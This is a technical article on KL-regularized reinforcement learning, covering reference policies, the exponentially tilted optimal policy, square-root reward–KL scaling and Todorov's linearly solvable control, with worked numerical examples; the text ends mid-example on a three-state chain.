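# KL-regularized reinforcement learning: reference policies in control and in language-model training

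## Background: policies, trajectories and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves its behavior by trial, guided by a numerical reward. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the learner maximizes reward minus a penalty that grows as its behavior departs from a reference behavior. The reference might be how a mechanical system moves when nobody steers it, or the text a language model produces before fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, measures the departure.

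*Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) traces the objective to Todorov's 2006 work on stochastic control, from which researchers brought it into reinforcement learning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to a large pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes the same objective for language models that learn to reason.

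### States, actions and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $P_0(s_0)$ over starting states, a transition rule $P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

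As an example, suppose a simulated robot has to walk to a target. The state contains the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and the location of the target, and an action is a set of motor commands. The next state may be partly random, because a foot can slip. The reward could be 1 on arrival and 0 before that.

Text generation fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A language model is already a policy because it computes a probability for each possible next token. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained has 50,257 tokens to choose from. The next state is the old text with the new token added at the end, so the current state and action fully determine it. In one of their tasks, the model is given 32 to 64 tokens from a book, adds 24 more, and receives a single reward for the style of the result.

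Some policies depend on the whole history of states and actions instead of the current state alone. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov et al., 2020) uses such policies because it hides part of the state from the reference, so the history can provide information missing from the reference's current input. The formulas below keep the same form if a history replaces $s_t$.

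### KL divergence

Let $p$ and $q$ be two probability distributions over the same outcomes. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

the average under $p$ of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Single terms can be negative, where $p$ makes an outcome rarer than $q$ does, but the sum cannot, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal.

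Write $\pi_0$ for the reference policy. Suppose that in some state $\pi_0$ moves the robot forward with probability 0.9 and turns it left with probability 0.1, while the trained policy $\pi$ does each with probability 0.5. The two directions come out differently:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.294+0.805=0.511$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.529-0.161=0.368$$

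The two policies' probabilities differ by the largest ratio on the left turn. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ weights that turn by 0.5, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ weights it by only 0.1. KL-regularized learning uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ as its penalty, with the trained policy as the first argument.

When the penalty uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, a policy can drop some of the reference's actions for a moderate penalty, but it cannot add actions that the reference never takes. Suppose the robot has a third action, a jump, which the reference never takes. If the trained policy jumps with probability 0.01, the sum contains the term $0.01\log(0.01/0)$, which is infinite, and no finite reward can make up for it. If that 0.01 comes out of the left turns, the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, rises only from 0.368 to 0.370. By contrast, a policy that always walks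 forward and never turns left has a $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ of only $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$.

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* includes this restriction in the definition of the control problem: a transition that has probability zero without control has probability zero under every control. His *Efficient computation of optimal actions* gives a reason for it. The controller sets the next-state probabilities directly, so without the restriction it could send the system straight to the goal.

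Language models rarely assign a token exactly zero probability, because their usual output layer gives every token some positive probability. But very small reference probabilities can still make the KL divergence large. If a policy always emits a token to which the reference assigns probability $10^{-6}$, that token alone contributes $\log 10^6\approx13.8$ nats.

### Trajectories, and why the environment cancels

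A trajectory $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$ is the record of one run. Its probability, in the form that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses, is a product of policy terms and transition terms:

$$\pi(\tau)=P_0(s_0)\,\Big[\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]\Big[\prod_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For the text generator every transition term along a possible run equals 1, and the product reduces to next-token probabilities multiplied together.

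It may seem hopeless to compute a KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories. There are more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens, and for the robot nobody may know the transition rule. But if two policies act in the same environment, $P_0$ and all the $P$ terms appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio $\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)$. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the resulting identity line by line:

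$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_0(\tau)\big)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first equality follows from the cancellation and the fact that the log of a product is a sum of logs. The second follows from fixing the state at step $t$ and averaging the log-ratio over the action that $\pi$ takes there, which gives the KL divergence at that state by definition.

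Suppose the robot stays upright with probability 0.95 after each forward step. A run with two forward steps and no fall then has probability $0.5\cdot0.95\cdot0.5\cdot0.95$ under the trained policy and $0.9\cdot0.95\cdot0.9\cdot0.95$ under the reference. The factors of 0.95 cancel, so the ratio is $0.25/0.81\approx0.31$ whatever the chance of a fall. Estimating the trajectory KL therefore requires only sampled runs and the probabilities that the two policies assign to the actions taken.

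The expectation in this identity runs over states that the trained policy visits, so a state it never reaches adds nothing to the penalty, however much the two policies differ there. The total also grows with trajectory length. If the robot's two policies kept the probabilities above in every state, the KL over 100 steps would be about 51 nats. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without the trajectory length. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, targeted 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, an average of a third of a nat per token. The identity also requires both policies to act in the same environment. If the reference's trajectories came from a floor with more grip, the transition terms would not cancel in the ratio, and the robot would be penalized for friction that it cannot change.

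Many formulations discount the reward and the penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The discounted sum of per-step divergences is not the KL between the original trajectory distributions. Levine treats the discount as part of the environment. At each step, the run passes with probability $1-\gamma$ into an absorbing state, where nothing more happens, so it survives to step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$. Both policies share this rule, so it cancels like any other transition term, and the discounted sum equals the KL between the trajectory distributions in this modified environment.

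### The objective

With $\beta$ as the penalty coefficient, the KL-regularized objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_0(\tau)\big),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a run. Work on control mostly uses the per-step form, and *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) derives it from a divergence between whole trajectories. Language-model papers tend to write the whole-sequence form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), for example, takes a prompt $x$ and treats the complete answer $y$ as one action. For such a single decision the maximizer has a closed form, the reference reweighted by exponentiated reward.

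The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of KL divergence from the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as setting how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference. In the robot's example, changing the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 adds a penalty of $0.511\beta$. The change is worthwhile only if it raises expected reward by more than 1.02 units when $\beta=2$, or by more than about 0.05 units when $\beta=0.1$.

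The coefficient $\beta$ can also change during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per update, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below.

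Reinforcement-learning algorithms often contain another KL term that is easy to confuse with this one. Trust-region methods use it to limit how far a policy moves from its previous version in a single update. Tirumala and colleagues observe that this limit restrains each iteration but doesn't necessarily constrain the final solution. A penalty for diverging from a lasting reference policy does constrain the final solution, because it is part of the objective that defines the best policy.

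### A uniform reference gives entropy regularization

Suppose the reference gives each of $|A|$ actions the same probability. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log|A|-H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Up to the constant $\log|A|$ per step, the learner now maximizes reward plus $\beta$ times entropy. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) identifies the result with the objective of Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm common in continuous control. The constant is harmless when the number of steps does not depend on the policy, as in a continuation of exactly 24 tokens or an endless discounted run. If the policy can end an episode early, $\log|A|$ per step becomes a charge for time and can change which policy is best.

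An entropy bonus helps exploration by discouraging a policy from settling on one action too soon. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, find the uniform reference harder to justify when the action space is large or has many dimensions. With continuous motor commands, a uniform reference exists only if the commands have a bounded range. For text, a uniform reference over 50,257 tokens makes all strings of the same length equally likely, so the penalty would not favor a grammatical sentence over gibberish.

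The connection also runs the other way. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_0(a|s)]+\beta H(\pi),$$

so any KL-regularized problem is an entropy-regularized problem with the reward $r+\beta\log\pi_0$. Levine relies on this when he assumes a uniform prior over actions without loss of generality. *Residual Policy Gradient* takes it a step further: if the reference is itself optimal for some earlier reward, under entropy regularization of the same strength, then the KL-regularized learner is in effect pursuing the earlier reward and the new one added together. The assumption is a strong one for a reference that someone fitted to human text, but it does make the penalty more than a leash.

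### Four settings and their notation

Methods that use this objective differ in what the learner chooses and where the reference comes from. In linearly solvable control, the learner picks next-state probabilities directly, so the policy and the dynamics are the same and there is no separate transition term to cancel. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy per task and pulls them all toward a shared policy learned at the same time. Behavior priors extend the learned reference to movement patterns that recur across tasks, while language-model fine-tuning normally keeps the original model fixed as the reference.

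| Setting | What the learner chooses at each step | Reference | Fixed or learned | Is the next state random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly solvable control | Probabilities of the next state | Passive dynamics: the same probabilities without control | Fixed | Yes, with the probabilities that the controller sets |
| Distral | An action in one of several tasks | Distilled policy, common to all tasks | Learned alongside the task policies | In general yes; the transition rule may differ by task |
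| Behavior priors | An action, such as a motor command for a simulated body | Behavior prior, often with access to only part of the state | Usually learned; a designer can also specify it by hand | In general yes |
| Language-model fine-tuning | The next token | Pretrained language model | Fixed | No, within a single answer |

The last entry changes in conversation, because the next state is random again if the state includes a user's replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* proves its identity for that case.

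Notation varies across the literature. Todorov minimizes a state cost $q(s)$ plus the KL divergence of the controlled dynamics from the passive dynamics. Setting $r=-q$ and $\beta=1$ turns his problem into maximizing reward minus KL, and his optimal cost-to-go $v(s)$, the minimum expected total cost from state $s$ onward, becomes a value $V(s)=-v(s)$. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* writes the same control problem in this reward form. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* also puts an explicit coefficient $\lambda$ in front of the divergence.

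Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so a reward $r$ with coefficient $\beta$ has the same optimal policy as a reward $r/\beta$ with coefficient 1. Tirumala and colleagues use a coefficient of 1, so the scale of the reward sets the trade-off. Galashov and colleagues call the coefficient $\alpha$, and Ziegler and colleagues write $\rho$ for the reference.

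In Distral, $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, so a larger value weakens the penalty. Teh and colleagues weight the divergence by $c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and an extra entropy bonus by $c_{\mathrm{Ent}}$, and define $\alpha=c_{\mathrm{KL}}/(c_{\mathrm{KL}}+c_{\mathrm{Ent}})$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{Distral}}=1/(c_{\mathrm{KL}}+c_{\mathrm{Ent}})$. The penalty coefficient in the sense used above is $\beta=c_{\mathrm{KL}}=\alpha/\beta_{\mathrm{Distral}}$, which reduces to $1/\beta_{\mathrm{Distral}}$ when there is no entropy bonus.

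## The optimal policy for a single decision

Consider a learner that acts once. It picks an option $a$, such as a robot's next move or a complete answer to a prompt, and receives the reward $r(a)$. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \beta>0.$$

If the number of options is finite, as it is for answers with a maximum length, a few lines of algebra give the optimal policy exactly.

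### Completing the divergence

The derivation in Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranges the objective into a constant minus a single KL divergence, much as completing the square turns a quadratic into a constant minus a square. Start by putting the reward and the penalty under one sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[r(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big].$$

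Since $r(a)=\beta\log e^{r(a)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to 1, which in general they don't. Their sum is the normalizer $Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{r(a)/\beta}$, the reference's average of exponentiated reward. Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted distribution

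$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Now replace the denominator with $Z\pi^*(a)$. The factor $Z$ comes out of the logarithm as a separate term, and because the probabilities $\pi(a)$ sum to 1, that term is $\beta\log Z$ for every policy:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. Its divergence is zero at $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive for every other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer and the maximum value is $\beta\log Z$. Uniqueness also follows from concavity. Expected reward is linear in $\pi$ and the penalty is strictly convex, so if two different policies tied for the maximum, a mixture of them would have a higher value than either.

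The identity shows that any policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. This divergence is to the tilted distribution $\pi^*$, whereas the penalty in the objective is a divergence to the reference. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the identity to justify comparing training methods by reward minus penalty. The comparison is sound only if the methods share the same reward, reference and $\beta$, because $\beta\log Z$ depends on all three. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the multi-step version, in which the shortfall is $\beta$ times the discounted sum of the per-step divergences from the optimal policy, averaged over the states that the learner's own policy visits.

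### Three replies

Suppose a language model has three possible replies to a question. It gives reply A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The weights in the table are $\pi_0(a)e^{r(a)/\beta}$, and each column of weights sums to $Z$.

| Reply | Reference | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
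| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.294 | 0.700 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.285 | 1.847 | 0.081 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.421 | 20.171 | 0.888 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2.384 | 1 | 22.719 | 1 |

At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.549 and a KL divergence of 0.680 from the reference, so the objective is $1.549-0.680=0.869$, which equals $\log 2.384$. At $\beta=0.5$ the expected reward is 2.745 and the KL divergence is 2.367, so the objective is $2.745-0.5\cdot2.367=1.562$, which equals $0.5\log 22.719$.

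At $\beta=1$, the reference policy scores 0.40. Always giving reply C earns the full reward of 3 but incurs a penalty of $\log 20\approx2.996$, so it scores only about 0.004. At $\beta=0.5$ the same policy scores 1.502, close to the maximum of 1.562.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives this optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero shows that $r(a)-\beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ has the same value for every option. In the example at $\beta=1$, reply A gives $0+0.869$, B gives $1-0.131$ and C gives $3-2.131$. All three equal 0.869, so moving a little probability from one reply to another does not improve the objective.

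### What the formula predicts

The optimal policy multiplies each option's reference probability by a positive factor. Options with zero reference probability therefore stay at zero, as the infinite penalty on them requires, and all other options keep a positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a policy with a full-support reference cannot collapse onto a few outputs. This is correct in the sense that no probability reaches exactly zero, but it offers little practical protection against collapse. At $\beta=0.1$, for example, reply A has a probability of about $1.3\times10^{-12}$, so in practice it would never be sampled.

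For two options $a$ and $b$, the normalizer cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

The optimal policy's log-odds between two actions differ from the reference's by the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. The reference favors A over C by 14 to 1, but C's reward is higher by 3. At $\beta=1$, the odds of C against A rise by a factor of $e^3\approx20$, which puts C ahead by 1.43 to 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the factor is $e^6\approx403$.

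In a language model, this means adding $r/\beta$ to each token's logit, the score the model turns into a probability. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, use it to steer generation without retraining the model. They reward tokens that lead toward unfamiliar internal representations, and the reweighting reduces to a linear combination of two sets of logits. The one-step formula is exact only if the choice of token has no effect on later reward. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that a kind of content earns almost no reward once any of the parallel answers has covered it, so they can use the immediate reward in place of the long-run reward.

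If two options have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their odds relative to each other the same as in the reference policy. Suppose reply C comes in two wordings, with reference probabilities 0.04 and 0.01. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.337 and 0.084, which is still 4 to 1. The objective has no term that would make them equally likely, and this matters for the diversity of fine-tuned models.

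Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies each weight and $Z$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the optimal policy stays the same and its value rises by $c$. Because the policy depends only on differences in reward, an option with a positive reward can still lose probability. An option gains probability only if $r(a)>\beta\log Z$. At $\beta=1$ this threshold is 0.869, so the probability of reply B, which has a reward of 1, rises from 0.25 to 0.285. At $\beta=0.5$ the threshold is 1.562, and B's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.081 even though its reward is well above the reference's average of 0.40.

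As $\beta$ grows, all the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ approach 1 and the optimum approaches the reference, so there is little to gain from leaving the reference. Liu proves that with rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon of $H$ steps, a learner that keeps the reference loses at most $H^3/(8\beta)$. For a single decision whose rewards span a range of width $w$, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, gives the bound $w^2/(8\beta)$. In the example at $\beta=1$, this bound is 1.125 and the actual loss is 0.469.

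As $\beta$ approaches zero, the total probability of the highest-reward options approaches one. Korbak and colleagues object to plain reward maximization for language models because its optimum puts all probability on the best sequences. The limit of the penalized problem differs from plain maximization only when several options tie for the highest reward. A reward maximizer may then split probability among them in any way, while the limit keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as in the reference policy.

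### The square-root law for small changes

How much reward does a given amount of KL buy? For large $\beta$ the answer is simple. Let $\mu$ and $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ be the mean and variance of the reward under the reference, and write $u(a)=(r(a)-\mu)/\beta$. Subtracting $\mu$ is harmless because constants do not matter. When $u$ is small, $e^u\approx1+u$, and the optimum is approximately

$$\pi^*(a)\approx\pi_0(a)\,\big(1+u(a)\big).$$

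The gain in expected reward over the reference is the average of $(r-\mu)u$ under $\pi_0$, which is $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$. The KL divergence is the average of $(1+u)\log(1+u)\approx u+u^2/2$. The first term averages to zero and the second to $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{gain}\approx\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}.$$

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL. For the three replies the variance is 0.54, and the approximation fares as follows.

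| β | Exact gain | Var/β | Exact KL | Var/(2β²) | Square-root law at the exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0587 | 0.0540 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 | 0.0571 |
| 1 | 1.149 | 0.540 | 0.680 | 0.270 | 0.857 |
| 0.5 | 2.345 | 1.080 | 2.367 | 1.080 | 1.599 |

The square-root law is within 3% of the exact gain at $\beta=10$ but underestimates it by a quarter at $\beta=1$. The law fails when differences in reward are no longer small compared with $\beta$, and whether it first overestimates or underestimates the gain depends on the skew of the rewards. Here a rare reply has an unusually high reward, so the law underestimates the gain. If the rare reply had an unusually low reward instead, the law would overestimate it. The law also fails at large KL divergences, because the highest reward here is 3. No policy can gain more than 2.6, but the square-root estimate keeps growing with the divergence.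 The tilted distribution's divergence from the reference never exceeds $\log20\approx3.0$ nats.

The law is exact at every $\beta$ if the reward has a Gaussian distribution under the reference. If its variance is $\sigma^2$, tilting raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the variance unchanged, and the KL is exactly $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a related upper bound. If the tails of the reward under the reference are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, no policy gains more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This $\sigma^2$ can be larger than the reward's actual variance, which is why the gain in the three-reply example can exceed the law without violating the bound. For bounded rewards, another version of the bound replaces $\sigma$ with the largest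 absolute reward. If the rewards in the example are shifted to run from −1.5 to 1.5, this bound is 1.75 at $\beta=1$, while the actual gain is 1.149. Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic for language models, since the usual reward model ends in a linear layer whose output has no upper limit.

Researchers saw the pattern in training before they had these proofs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL. The KL penalty is very unlikely to have caused this, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL typically stayed below 100 nats, which made the penalty less than 0.1 units of reward. The paper's explanation is that for a small change in policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change, while the KL changes in proportion to the square of the change.

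That argument applies to almost any smooth path away from the reference, even a poor one, and tilting only gives the steepest line. A straight line in such a plot is therefore weak evidence that training has found the optimum. The expansion also becomes unreliable once the KL of a whole answer reaches several nats, so a line that stays straight that far needs another explanation, such as rewards that are close to Gaussian.

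Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the approximation with an equality. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)=r/\beta-\log Z$. Average this under $\pi^*$, then under $\pi_0$, and subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big].$$

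For the three replies at $\beta=1$, the two divergences are 0.680 and 0.469, and their sum is the gain of 1.149. The equality rules out the square root as a general law, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate the result when they present it as disproving the square-root scaling. When the tilt is small, each divergence is about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\beta^2)$ and the equality reduces to the square-root law. For Gaussian rewards, both the divergence formula and the square-root law hold exactly.

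### Recovering the reward from a policy

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The reference, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ and the value of $\beta$ are enough to compute the first term for the three replies, which gives −0.869, 0.131 and 2.131. The gaps of 1 and 2 are correct, but each value is 0.869 below the true reward. Observing the policy further cannot recover this constant, because rewards of (0, 1, 3) and (10, 11, 13) lead to the same policy. Each prompt has its own unknown constant, so we can infer from the policy which of two replies to the same prompt earns more, but not whether a reply to one prompt earns more than a reply to another.

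Recovering the scale of the reward also requires knowing $\beta$, because the policy ratio determines only $r/\beta$. The inversion also assumes that the policy is optimal. For a half-trained policy, the formula gives the reward for which that policy would have been optimal, which may be quite different from the one used in training.

The missing constant does not affect learning from comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels when both answers are to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues use this to fit a policy directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. They also prove that policy ratios can represent any set of preferences that a reward function could express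 under this model, provided the reference gives every answer positive probability.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, instead starts from known rewards and fits the logarithmic equation by least squares. The constant is hard to compute for text because it is an average over every possible answer. Zhang treats it as the regression's free intercept.

### A fixed penalty and a hard limit on KL

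A designer can limit KL instead of penalizing it, by choosing the policy with the highest expected reward among those with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\Delta$. Mroueh presents both problems. The solution under a limit is again the reference times exponentiated reward, with $\beta$ chosen so that the KL equals $\Delta$. Since the KL of the optimum rises as $\beta$ falls, each attainable limit corresponds to one $\beta$. For the three replies, a limit of 0.680 nats selects the same policy as a penalty with $\beta=1$. A limit above $\log20$ has no effect, because always giving reply C satisfies it.

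In the limited problem, the coefficient is the extra reward per nat that a slightly looser limit would allow. At $\Delta=0.680$, loosening the limit by 0.01 nats allows about 0.01 more units of reward.

A fixed coefficient and a hard limit respond differently when the reward changes. If every reward doubles and $\beta$ stays at 1, the optimal policy becomes the one in the last column of the first table, and the KL rises from 0.680 to 2.367. Under a hard limit of 0.680, the policy would not change, and the matching coefficient would double to 2. A limit thus removes the dependence on the reward's scale, which is often arbitrary when the reward comes from a trained model. The drawback is that the policy uses the full 0.680 nats however little there is to gain, even if the replies differ by only a thousandth of a unit of reward.

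Mroueh limits the average KL over prompts, so a single coefficient applies to all of them, and prompts on which the reward varies more take up a larger share of the allowed KL. Limiting the KL for each prompt separately would require a separate coefficient for each. Adjusting $\beta$, as Ziegler and colleagues did, blurs the distinction between a penalty and a limit, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes this practice as common.

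A policy can meet a KL target without having the highest expected reward possible at that KL. Best-of-$N$ sampling, for example, draws $N$ replies from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. With four draws from the three replies, its expected reward is 1.13 and its KL from the reference is 0.46 nats. The tilted distribution with the same KL has an expected reward of about 1.32.

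Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this gap on language models for two tasks, safety and summarization. They first estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL from the reference model's own samples, by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\Big(r,\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\Big).$$

Best-of-$N$ came close to the estimated limit on both tasks. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it. So a model can fall far short of the tilted distribution even when trained on the intended reward.

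The estimate of $Z$ can be unreliable when $\beta$ is small, because a few rare samples dominate the average. In the three-reply example at $\beta=0.5$, reply C contributes 89% of $Z$ but makes up only 5% of the samples. There is a 36% chance that twenty samples don't include C, in which case the estimate of $Z$ is near 2.7 instead of 22.7.

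## Control problems that become linear

When a controller acts many times, each action affects future costs as well as the cost of the current step. The usual way to account for future costs is to solve an equation that contains a minimization over actions in every state, which is hard for large problems. In the class of problems that Todorov introduced, the minimization can be solved in advance with the formula for a single decision, which leaves a linear equation.

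### Choosing the next state directly

In Todorov's problems the controller sets the next-state probabilities itself, and the reference is the passive dynamics $\pi_0(s'|s)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ without control. If the controller replaces it with $\pi(s'|s)$, the step costs

$$q(s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $q(s)$ is a state cost that the designer can choose freely. Todorov interprets the divergence as an expected payment. Before each move, the controller offers the system a price of $\log(\pi(s'|s)/\pi_0(s'|s))$ for every possible next state, and pays the price of the state that comes up. The price is negative for states that the controller has made less likely, so there it collects money.

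Suppose the process ends when the system reaches a goal, which control theorists call a first-exit problem. Let $v(s)$ be the smallest expected total cost from state $s$ to the end. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the cost of this step and the expected cost of everything after it:

$$v(s)=q(s)+\min_{\pi}\Big\{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big)+\sum_{s'}\pi(s'|s)\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

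The problem in braces is a single decision with reward $-v(s')$ and $\beta=1$. Its smallest cost is therefore minus the log of the normalizer:

$$v(s)=q(s)-\log\sum_{s'}\pi_0(s'|s)\,e^{-v(s')}.$$

Now define the desirability $z(s)=e^{-v(s)}$, which is large where the remaining cost is small. Changing the sign of the equation and exponentiating both sides gives

$$z(s)=e^{-q(s)}\sum_{s'}\pi_0(s'|s)\,z(s').$$

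This equation is linear in $z$. At the goal $z=e^{-q}$, which is 1 if the goal is free. The optimal transition is the tilted distribution for the same single decision:

$$\pi^*(s'|s)=\frac{\pi_0(s'|s)\,z(s')}{\sum_{s''}\pi_0(s''|s)\,z(s'')}.$$

The optimal controller multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the state it leads to. Each step of policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary problems, solves a linear system to evaluate the current policy and then improves that policy. Todorov notes that a problem in his class can be solved with one such linear system, which is half a step of policy iteration.

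### A chain with three states

Consider a chain with states 1 and 2 and a free goal, state 3. From state 1 the system passively stays or moves to 2, with probability 1/2 each. From state 2 it moves to 1 or 3, again with probability 1/2 each. Every step from a non-goal state costs $\ln 2$, so $e^{-q}=1/2$ and the equations are

$$z(1)=\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12z(1)+\tfrac12z(2)\Big],\qquad z(2)=\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12z(1)+\tfrac12\Big].$$

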